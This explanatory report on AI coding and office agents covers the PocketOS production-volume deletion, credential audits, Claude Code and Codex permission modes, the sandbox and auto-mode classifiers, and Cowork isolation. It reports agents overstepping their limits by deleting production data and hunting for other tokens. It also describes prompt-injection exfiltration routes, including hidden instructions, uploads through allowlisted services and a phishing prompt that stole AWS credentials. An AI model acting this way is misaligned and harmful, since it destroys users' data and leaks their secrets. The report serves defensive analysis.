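The agent could read the token because it was stored on a developer's machine. If PocketOS had stored the token elsewhere, or had run the agent in a sandbox that blocked access to that file, the agent could not have sent this command unless it found another credential with the same permissions. Keeping the token out of the agent's reach was the only change that would have stopped the deletion without requiring Railway to build anything.

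A delay would also have made the command harmless. When a person deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, Railway kept the data for 48 hours in case they changed their mind. The API had no such delay. If it had, Crane could have cancelled the deletion, having noticed it within minutes. A confirmation step is less certain to work, because an agent can send a second request as easily as the first. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete, for instance by text message or email, but an agent that can read the inbox could complete an email confirmation.

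Separate backups would have made the deletion much less serious, though they would not have stopped it. Crane called Railway's volume backups "a copy in the same blast radius as the original". Railway had already warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A customer, tlonny, had asked for a way around this on Railway's forum, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, worried that they might "accidentally wipe prod only to discover backups are gone too".

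PocketOS's backups still existed. Abdelwahab writes that the API call marked them as deleted along with the volume, so they looked unavailable in the dashboard. Abdelwahab adds that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer asks for them. Crane had no way to check either of these things.

### A staging task with production access

The agent was assigned to work in staging, but it could also reach production because the machine it ran on held a token for production. The deletion command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which didn't show which environment the volume belonged to. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

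Railway would have refused to delete anything in production if the agent had used a project token for staging, but an account token covers both environments. A team can test an agent's access by having it try to read something harmless in production, such as a database name. If the read succeeds, the agent has production access, even if its task is labeled as staging work.

Similar accidents followed. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that in September Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. The user had told it to change only a test copy of the project. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law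 Notes*, blames a Windows directory junction, a folder that links to another folder. The junction led from the copy to the real files. A sandbox that allowed writing only inside the copy would normally have blocked this, because the operating system checks where a link leads before allowing a write.

### Auditing an agent's credentials

A credential audit lists every credential an agent can read and the worst action each one allows. It has to run under the agent's user account, with the same environment variables. Places to search include the project folder, old scripts, and the settings files that command-line tools leave in the home folder.

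The next step is to check with the provider what each credential allows. Its name is no guide, since PocketOS's token was "for domains" but allowed more than that. A quick way to check a Railway token is to request the account holder's name and email address through the API. The request works with an account token but fails with a workspace or project token.

Some credentials can't be restricted to fewer permissions. According to Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, anyone with a connection string for Prisma Postgres, a hosted database, can read and write the whole database, and there is no read-only connection string. Other credentials give indirect access to production. Railway can deploy an app automatically whenever someone uploads code to a chosen GitHub branch, so anyone with a key that can upload to that branch can change the live service.

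The table shows an audit for an invented company that wants its agent to fix a bug in staging.

| Credential the agent can read | Why it is there | Worst action it allows | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway project token for staging | Deploying test versions | Delete the test data | Keep |
| Railway account token in an old script | Managing domains | Delete every production volume in the account | Revoke |
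| Prisma connection string for production | A monthly sales report | Copy or erase every customer record | Replace the password and run the report on another machine |
| GitHub key | Uploading code | Put faulty code into the live service | Switch off automatic deployment |
| Key for the company's email service | Sending receipts | Email every customer | Swap for a test key |

The task requires only the first credential and some way to upload the finished fix. Before the audit, the agent could have destroyed or damaged the live service in three ways, and the person who assigned the bug might not have thought of any of them.

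Revoking a credential is better than moving it, because a credential that no longer exists can't leak. Many teams keep passwords with their hosting company instead of on laptops, which puts them out of an agent's easy reach but leaves them exposed if the host is breached. On 21 October 2026, Railway disclosed that an intruder may have read customers' stored environment variables, in some cases in decrypted form.

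### Making deletion reversible

Audits miss things, and some agents need the power to delete. Reversibility is a separate protection that works after a harmful command has succeeded.

Within a week, Railway had extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API (Railway, *Changelog #0288*, 2026). The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time, and it may not cover every way of losing a volume. In May, a customer who had accidentally replaced a production volume asked for help on Railway's forum (muckenhammer-create, *Production Data Loss*, 2026). According to the reply, the 48-hour grace period applies to deleted volumes but apparently not to wiped ones.

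Unlike its API, Railway's own agent stages destructive changes, preparing them for a user to review and apply. Later in May, another customer, danniel-porto (2026), posted *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*. The agent had flagged the volume as possibly corrupted and proposed replacing it. The customer's screenshots showed that the changes had been discarded before they took effect, so the data was still there.

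For backups, Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends three layers:

- Volume backups are scheduled snapshots, and daily ones last six days. They help with a bad update, but wiping the volume removes them.
- Point-in-time recovery keeps a continuous record of changes and can rebuild the database as it was at any moment in roughly the past four weeks. The rebuilt copy appears next to the original, so the owner can compare the two. It has to be on before the accident.
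- A logical dump is an export of the database into a file that its owner can keep anywhere. Railway states that only dumps kept offsite survive the deletion of a volume or project.

With a nightly dump, PocketOS could have restored its data on Friday afternoon to its state from the previous night. Railway suggests storing the dump either in a separate Railway bucket (a store for files) or with another company. Using another company gives better protection against a stray account token, which can do anything its owner can do anywhere in the Railway account. This kind of separation helped William Baude, a University of Chicago law professor, in November 2026. Claude deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages, and Cross reports that Baude recovered them only because Claude could not reach Dropbox's version history.

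Railway also advises customers to practise restoring a dump into a spare database, and to record how long the restore took and how old the dump was. Customers then know how long an outage would last and how much work they would lose, both of which Crane learned during the emergency.

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a transactional sandbox, in which an agent's action either finishes properly or is fully undone. The sandbox copies the agent's workspace beforehand and automatically restores the copy if something goes wrong. It blocked all 20 attempts at forbidden commands and reversed all 20 failures that the researchers induced. These results are encouraging, but the test was small. Even if the attempts were independent, a system that failed 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting through 20 without a failure. Copying the 250 MB workspace raised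 the time to install a software package from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, an increase of about 39%, though the paper reports it as 14.5%.

*DeltaBox* (2026) avoids most of the copying by saving only what changed between one state and the next, both in files and in the memory of running programs. According to Rashidi, saving and restoring then take less than ten milliseconds each. If an agent runs 40 commands in a minute, copying 250 MB before each one would add about 73 seconds, while DeltaBox would add under half a second. Its main purpose is to speed up training and search, where an agent returns to the same point many times to try another path, but a fast checkpoint before every command is also useful for safety.

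YoloFS, another system in Rashidi's survey, builds the protection into the file system. Its designers reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, then proposed holding an agent's file changes in a staging area and using snapshots to correct mistakes.

### What a rollback cannot undo

None of these research systems would have saved PocketOS's database. They record the state of the machine or workspace the agent uses, but the volume was on Railway's servers. A rollback would have restored the developer's machine to its state before the command, but the volume would still have been missing.

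Restoring the right system can still leave it inconsistent with others. When PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, its newest customers were missing from the database, but Stripe still had their records and kept billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. The later recovery presumably made it much easier, but came too late to prevent the disruption at rental counters on Saturday morning.

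Messages and disclosures are even harder to undo. If an agent emails every customer the wrong invoice, the company can apologise but can't make anyone forget the email. If an agent posts a password in public, deleting the post doesn't stop people who have already copied the password from using it. The owner has to replace the password, which is easy to get wrong. Datta warns that creating a new Prisma connection string leaves the old one working. Limiting the agent's access beforehand is the only real protection against actions like these.

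### How the parties divided the blame

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had "violated every principle I was given". This is no better as evidence than the Replit agent's confession. The rule the agent quoted from its instructions covered destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, not the deletion of a cloud volume. Crane says that PocketOS's own project rules also failed, much as Lemkin's freeze had. He left the model's responsibility for a later post, but argued that buying a better model would not solve the problem because he was already using the best one on sale. Rashidi cites measurements in which agents took well-meant actions outside their task at rates of up to 17.1%, and found that none of the access control papers in the survey dealt with this problem.

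Crane accused Cursor of advertising protections that didn't work. Cursor's documentation mentioned guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production environments. He also cited a December 2025 case in which an agent deleted files after being told not to run anything, and a Cursor employee then acknowledged a critical bug in the product's planning mode. His post does not say which of Cursor's protections PocketOS had switched on, so his accusation is hard to judge. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented publicly when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery.

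Railway accepted that its API should have delayed the deletion. Cooper otherwise blamed the customer's side, telling ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had received a token with full permissions. Abdelwahab was more willing to fault Railway's design, and promised to review how customers choose tokens. He recommended that agents use Railway's newer connection for AI tools, which lets the user select the projects an agent may reach and leaves no token on the disk. He went too far in claiming that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, or ignore the new connection and, as PocketOS's agent did, call the old API with any token it finds.

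Crane accepted some blame, writing "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer" in a reply that PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes. He added that someone who pays for airbags isn't at fault when a crash reveals that the car has none. The complaint is fair about the missing delay, which Railway already provided in its dashboard, but weaker about the backups, because Railway had published their main limitation. Railway still seems to deserve more of the blame, because one change to its API, made within days, protected every customer's volumes from the same command, whereas PocketOS could secure only its own machines.

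## Claude Code and the limits of asking for approval

Crane wanted Railway to get a person's confirmation before deleting anything. Claude Code launched with a broader version of that requirement. It could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic's engineers thought this would work because most users were developers, who knew what a command such as `rm -rf` does and could judge each request.

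Approval fatigue appeared within weeks. In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox so the agent could do more without asking. It later added auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. According to Anthropic's current documentation, new terminal sessions on every plan start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another mode.

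Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes:

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads | Sensitive work |
| Accept edits | Reads, file edits and common file commands in the project folder | Code the user will review afterwards |
| Plan | Reads, and exploratory commands that the classifier approves | Studying a project before changing it |
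| Auto | Whatever the classifier doesn't block | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Reads and pre-approved actions, with everything else refused | Automated scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Isolated containers and virtual machines |

### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved about 93% of permission prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

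Neither number measures how many harmful actions people approved, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 10,000 requests include 10 harmful ones. A careful user who refuses all 10, along with 690 harmless ones, approves 93%. So does a careless user who approves all 10 and refuses 700 harmless ones, perhaps because they wanted the work done differently.

Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests. That fits with people approving permission requests by reflex. But a plan also gives people much more to disagree with, and rejecting one doesn't mean it was dangerous.

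An experiment in the same post is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

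Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. That leaves 110 commands that got past both. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have raised the share blocked only from 89% to 89.6%.

The testers had little at stake, since they weren't working on their own projects. Someone about to change their own company's live database would presumably read more carefully. Some of the decline over a session may also come from selection, because people who click quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic also has a product to promote. But the gap is so large that these objections probably don't reverse the result for routine work.

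People also respond to prompts by switching them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. OpenAI had the same problem with Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with `python`, which allows almost any program to run. One settings file pre-approved a command that starts another Codex agent with no sandbox or prompts.

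Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code auto-approve about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Watching the agent and interrupting when needed may be a better use of attention than reading every request, but it depends on the user noticing that something has gone wrong. That gets harder as commands get longer or several agents run at once.

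### What the sandbox allows by default

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which announced the sandbox, reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. This figure measures interruptions rather than safety, since a sandbox that allowed everything could remove all the prompts and protect nothing. Fewer prompts may still improve safety indirectly, because someone who used to get 100 a day would now get 16 and have more time to read each one.

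The sandbox is off until the user turns it on. With it on, Anthropic's current documentation gives these defaults for a shell command:

- **Reading:** nearly the whole computer, including files that contain credentials.
- **Writing:** the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added.
- **Network:** no internet hosts at first. In Manual mode the user decides when a command needs a new one. In auto mode the agent lists the hosts a command needs, the classifier reviews the list, and the permission ends with the command.

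These defaults might not have saved PocketOS's database. The agent could still have read the token, which was in an ordinary file. The network limit would have stopped the deletion only if nobody had allowed access to Railway's API, and work on a Railway staging environment could easily have required that access. The filter allows or blocks requests by host name, so it treats a request to delete a production volume like any other request to Railway.

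Users can close part of this gap by listing credential files that sandboxed commands may not read. They can also mask a credential, so that the command receives only a placeholder and the proxy fills in the real value. But Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so a forgotten file, like the one at PocketOS, stays readable.

### Programs that a command starts

A short command can start many programs. For example, `npm install` downloads packages of JavaScript code and may run their setup scripts. The user, or the classifier, approves the command without seeing what those scripts do. If the sandbox restricted only `npm` itself, a malicious setup script could run with all the user's permissions and overwrite files anywhere in their home folder. The agent's own code raises the same problem, since a command to run the tests runs whatever the agent has put in them.

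For this reason the operating system applies the limits to every program that a sandboxed command starts, and to any programs those start in turn. On Linux they all run in a separate network environment that they can reach out of only through Claude Code's proxy. The malicious script could still damage the project folder, but it couldn't write to the rest of the home folder or connect to an unapproved host.

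Some files in the project folder are also off limits, including Claude Code's settings, the shell's start-up files and git's hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically. A command that edited these could leave instructions for another program to carry out later, outside the sandbox.

By design, if a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. In Manual mode the user decides, in auto mode the classifier decides, and in bypass mode the command runs without approval. A rule that pre-approves a command also pre-approves the retry outside the sandbox, which a user who wrote the rule to avoid prompts may not expect. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. An organisation that relies on the sandbox should change both defaults by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false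 and `failIfUnavailable` to true.

### Project settings that took effect too early

Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had answered.

In the simplest case, the cause was a settings file inside the project. Such a file can define hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments. Claude Code read the file at startup, before it displayed the trust prompt. A developer who downloaded a stranger's project only to review it could therefore run the stranger's command by starting Claude Code in the folder.

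Approval prompts offered no protection because the command came from the settings file and the model never proposed it. The sandbox for shell commands wouldn't have helped either, since hooks run outside it with the user's full access.

Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts before it reads or runs anything from the project's settings. Its engineers advise other developers to treat a project's configuration like a request from the internet, even though the file is already on the user's disk. In the current version, even after the user accepts, a project's settings can't start a session in auto or bypass mode or switch off the sandbox's file limits. Codex may also stay in a read-only mode until the user trusts the folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

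### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written, except those broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. It then allows most reads and edits within the project folder without review. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that these are withheld because an agent could argue that a deletion is safe since the user implicitly agreed to it, and a web page or file could contain a prompt injection. But without this text, if the agent asks to cancel job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent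 looked it up or made it up.

Anthropic designed the classifier partly around accidents and near misses at the company. In one, an agent got a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS did. Auto mode should block that search, since the tokens may belong to a different task. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.

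The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation. If Lemkin had told Claude Code to change nothing, the classifier, a second model, would have checked each action it reviewed against that instruction. This is safer than relying on the agent alone, but it doesn't guarantee that the limit will hold, because Claude Code compresses the older parts of a long conversation and can lose the message containing the limit. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee, but a deny rule, like other rules in the harness, can miss what a script does.

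### What gets past the classifier

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Its employees had either refused these actions at the time or flagged them afterwards. The classifier blocked about 83% and missed about 17%, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier and changed the model it runs on, so the miss rate may now be lower.

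In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and Claude proposed a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier treated the request as permission because the two were somewhat related.

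The classifier did better on artificial attempts to leak data, missing 5.7% of 1,000. An agent that sends passwords to an unknown server is easier to spot than one that is doing roughly what the user asked.

Anthropic could have caught more overeager actions by blocking more harmless ones. The classifier works in two stages. A quick check tends to block, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first flags. On its own, the quick check missed 6.6% of overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

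Suppose a company's agents send 100,000 actions a month to the classifier, and one in 1,000 is harmful. Of the 100 harmful actions, the classifier blocks 83 and lets 17 through. It also blocks about 400 harmless ones. The quick check alone would let through only about seven harmful actions, but it would raise nearly 8,500 false alarms.

The harmful share is invented, and the results scale with it:

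| Assumed share of harmful actions | Harmful actions a month | Missed a month | Missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 17 | 204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1.7 | about 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.17 | about 2 |

Even in the last row, the company should expect about two harmful actions a year to get through. At the costs assumed in the earlier database example, two wipes would cost $1 million on the live system but only $1,000 on a staging copy, so limiting the agent's access still matters.

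Auto mode also makes it practical to run agents for longer, so they are likely to take more actions. If the company's agents took ten times as many actions with the same error rate, ten times as many harmful actions would get through.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try something else. If three different harmful attempts each had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. This estimate is rough because real attempts at the same goal probably share weaknesses and so aren't independent. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. An unattended run usually has nobody to ask, so the agent keeps working without running the blocked action.

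Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions that used manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users choose their mode. If people switch to manual approval for risky work, those sessions could contain more harm even if approval prevents some of it.

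Auto mode is very likely an improvement on prompts that people approve by reflex, and certainly on having no checks. It's less clear that it should run without a sandbox, as it currently does by default. *Choose a permission mode* says that auto mode doesn't need isolation, though a sandbox or container adds protection. Anthropic's engineers describe the classifier as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one, and the arithmetic supports their view. Anthropic still tells users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production.

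### How Codex compares

Codex separates what the agent can do from when it must ask for approval. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three levels of access. With `read-only`, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. With `workspace-write`, it can also edit the project and run routine commands there. With `danger-full-access`, it has no sandbox. A separate approval policy has three common settings: ask before any command outside a trusted set, ask only when the agent needs to leave the sandbox, or never ask.

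Because these are separate settings, a user can remove the prompts and keep the limits. An agent set to `workspace-write` and "never ask" can work all night in its project folder but can't grant itself access beyond it. Network access is off by default. For projects under version control, OpenAI recommends `workspace-write` with prompts when the agent needs to go beyond its limits. For other folders it recommends read-only access, presumably because a bad edit there is harder to reverse.

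Codex also has Auto-review, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox stays the same, but a second agent answers the requests that would otherwise go to the user.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On by default |
| Default reviewer | The classifier | The user |
| What the automatic reviewer checks | Most actions other than reads and project edits | Actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox |
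| Results of earlier commands | Withheld from the reviewer | Available to the reviewer |
| After repeated refusals | Goes back to asking the user, if one is present | Stops the current turn |

Trębacz and colleagues use 10,000 actions to illustrate how this worked inside OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox without review. Without auto-review, each of the other 720 would have prompted a person for approval. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

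Like Claude Code's 93%, an approval rate of 99% doesn't show whether the reviewer is careful. To check this, Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on artificial cases of overeager behaviour, and it refused 90.3%. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 83%, because Anthropic used real incidents and OpenAI wrote its own. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to offer guarantees.

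The two companies disagree about what a reviewer should read. Codex's reviewer sees the results of earlier commands and the agent's visible messages, which help it understand a request but can also contain hostile text. When Anthropic gave its classifier this material, the classifier did worse on overeager actions.

In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, tested both products with 72 prompt injection scenarios, repeating each ten times. Anthropic reports that none of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The classifier contributed little to Claude's result, since only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models with auto mode off and no approval prompts, compared with 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. Auto-review therefore blocked most of the attacks that would have worked,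 but the underlying model was more vulnerable. The test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

OpenAI turns on Auto-review for its own staff, so engineers can leave approvals to the reviewer. They can't turn off the sandbox, because the company's managed settings rule out full access and permit only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` sandboxes. Access to an unfamiliar internet address needs approval.

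## Claude Cowork and the risks of read access

Claude Code's approval prompts are useful only if the user understands the commands they show. Claude Cowork, the desktop agent that Anthropic released in January 2026, is for general office work, such as organising files and analysing documents, and most of its users aren't programmers. Anthropic gives the example of `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in `.tmp` from the current folder and its subfolders. Someone who can't tell that command from one that deletes everything can't usefully approve either. Anthropic's engineers therefore wanted a limit that didn't depend on the user's judgment, and chose a virtual machine.

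### Inside the virtual machine

In the first version, the whole agent ran inside a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer. The only parts of the user's disk it could reach were the folder the user had picked for the work and a folder named `.claude`. Passwords and keys stayed in the host's keychain, the operating system's store for them. The virtual machine got a one-session token with reduced permissions, which could be cancelled without affecting the user's own login. The PocketOS agent came across a forgotten credential elsewhere on the disk, which an agent confined this way could not have done.

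Cowork's first version also had no program that could allow a command to run outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, a hidden instruction or a tired user's approval can lead to this.

Cowork's control loop, which passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results, at first ran inside the virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, the agent failed too, and the user couldn't ask it what had gone wrong. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host, but commands and any code Claude writes still run inside the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, Cowork can now keep reading files and fetching web pages while the virtual machine is down, and only commands and code stop working.

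Anthropic says the move had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still confines the code the agent runs. That seems right for code, but the agent's file tools and web requests now run on the host, where Cowork's own permission software restricts them to the connected folders and the company's network settings. A bug in that software probably matters more than it used to. Anthropic's engineers found that the standard isolation tools held up across their products, while the parts they had built around those tools failed. Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, reports that experts showed how Cowork could break out of its isolation and reach files on a Mac, and that Anthropic partially mitigated the problem.

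### The three folder modes

Cowork offers three levels of access to a folder:

| Mode | Change files | Delete files | Damage still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | No | No | Leaking the contents |
| Read-write without deletion | Yes | No | Leaking the contents, or overwriting good work |
| Read-write | Yes | Yes | All of these, and deletion |

Read-only access is enough for summarising a folder of signed contracts. If the agent picks up hostile instructions, read-only access also stops it from saving them in the folder, where it might read them again in a later session. Anthropic expects hostile instructions that persist in this way to become a bigger problem as agents keep more files and notes between sessions.

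Links between folders can bypass any of these modes. If Cowork checked a path before working out where it led, a link inside an approved folder could give it access to the rest of the disk, much as Claude Code followed a Windows link to 48,000 real files in September. Cowork has to find out where a link leads before checking whether access is allowed.

In the version of Claude Desktop that runs on third-party platforms, administrators can list the folders that users may connect and mark some of them read-only. Anthropic warns administrators not to list a user's home folder, because it holds private keys and Claude can read every listed folder, whether or not it is marked read-only. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* likewise tells users to keep financial records, passwords and personal data out of any folder Claude can access.

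### How an agent leaks without write access

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three abilities that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data;
- exposure to text that an attacker could have written;
- a way to send information out.

An agent with all three can leak the data without permission to change a single file.

The weakness behind this is prompt injection, a term Willison coined. A language model receives its user's request, the web pages it opens and the emails it reads as one sequence of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts are instructions from its user. If an email contains an instruction to forward password-reset messages to some address, the model may follow it as if the user had written it. Willison named the problem after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website runs as a database command.

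Willison points out that an agent can pass data to an attacker by loading an image or by showing a link for the user to click, since the address of a web request can contain text. Even a "read-only" web tool, which changes nothing on the sites it visits, sends each site a request that can carry data.

*The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) demonstrated this on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat assistant, which keeps a summary of what it has learned about each user. Paul looked for a way to extract this information through Claude's web tools, one of which Anthropic designed to be read-only. During an ordinary-looking conversation, Claude sent out Paul's full name, employer and answers to security questions without any sign to the user.

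Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this kind of theft. Access to private data is usually the reason for having an office agent, and untrusted text is hard to avoid because every supplier's invoice comes from outside. The remaining option is to stop the agent from sending data out. Willison lists cases from 2023 to 2025 in ChatGPT, Slack, GitHub Copilot and many other products, and writes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route the data had taken. A vendor can't do this for someone who combines several companies' tools in a risky way.

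### A phishing exercise at Anthropic

An attacker can also get the user to deliver the instructions. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, with a request along the lines of "can you run this for me?" Most of the prompt read like routine setup, but one step told Claude to read the file that holds the user's AWS credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Over 25 runs of the same prompt, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

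The 96% figure comes from a single prompt, so it isn't a general failure rate, and a newer model might refuse more often. The cause of the failure is harder to fix through training, because Anthropic's safeguards in and around the model compare what the agent does with what the user wants, and here the user had typed the request. Anthropic adds that a human contractor would have done the same with this script. That may be true of a hurried contractor, but a careful one might have asked why a setup task needed to send a password file to a stranger.

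Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked. One is to keep the agent from accessing the credentials file, as Cowork does unless the user connects the folder that contains it. The other is an egress control, which limits outgoing network connections. In Manual mode, Claude Code's sandbox would have left the decision about the new address to the user, who already trusted the script, so a limit set by an administrator would have been safer.

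After the exercise, the researchers shared the working prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Any of those agents might have followed the prompt. The team added a canary, a distinctive string of text that would show up if an agent picked up the message.

### A leak through an approved destination

Egress controls usually rely on an allowlist, which permits traffic to listed destinations and blocks everything else. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own service because the product can't work without it.

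Two days after Cowork's release, the security company PromptArmor showed that this was enough for a leak. In its report *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects a folder of confidential property documents, then gives Claude a document from the internet to help analyse them. Hidden text in that document tells Claude to upload one of the confidential files to the attacker's account on Anthropic's service. The network filter allows the upload because the service is on its list of permitted destinations, and Cowork never asks the user for approval. The uploaded file contains financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

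PromptArmor's main demonstration used Haiku, Anthropic's small model, but a similar attack worked on the larger Opus 4.5. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying flaw in claude.ai, and PromptArmor says that Anthropic acknowledged it but did not fix it. At launch, Anthropic told Cowork's users to look out for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". PromptArmor quotes Willison's objection that it is unfair to ask this of people who don't program. The objection looks right, because the hidden text was practically invisible and the upload was just one of the commands Claude ran.

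The data got out even though the virtual machine worked as intended throughout. Anthropic's engineers now recommend treating each allowlist entry as permission to use every function that the agent can reach there. They had previously thought of the allowlist as a set of safe places to connect to. The table applies the new approach to Anthropic's service, as it was before the fix, and to two invented entries.

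| Permitted destination | Why the agent needs it | What else the entry allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's service | Running the model | Uploading files to anyone's Anthropic account |
| A site where programmers share code | Downloading a library | Posting a document in a public project |
| A cloud storage company | Fetching the firm's templates | Saving files in a stranger's account |

To fix the leak, Anthropic put a proxy inside the virtual machine to intercept traffic to its service. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic couldn't enforce the token rule on its own servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer. A stolen file uploaded with the attacker's valid key would look like the attacker's own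 file.

The fix covers only one destination, so a company that adds a storage provider to the allowlist needs a similar check to distinguish its own account from a stranger's. If the provider doesn't support such a check, it may be better to copy the templates into the agent's folder and leave the provider off the allowlist.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

Newer models are much harder to fool with prompt injections. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time within 100. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports attack success rates of about 0.1% with one attempt and 5–6% after 100 on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, against an attacker that adapts as it goes.

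Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has more recent figures from another Gray Swan benchmark, which uses 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. These figures aren't comparable with the ones for Opus 4.7.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

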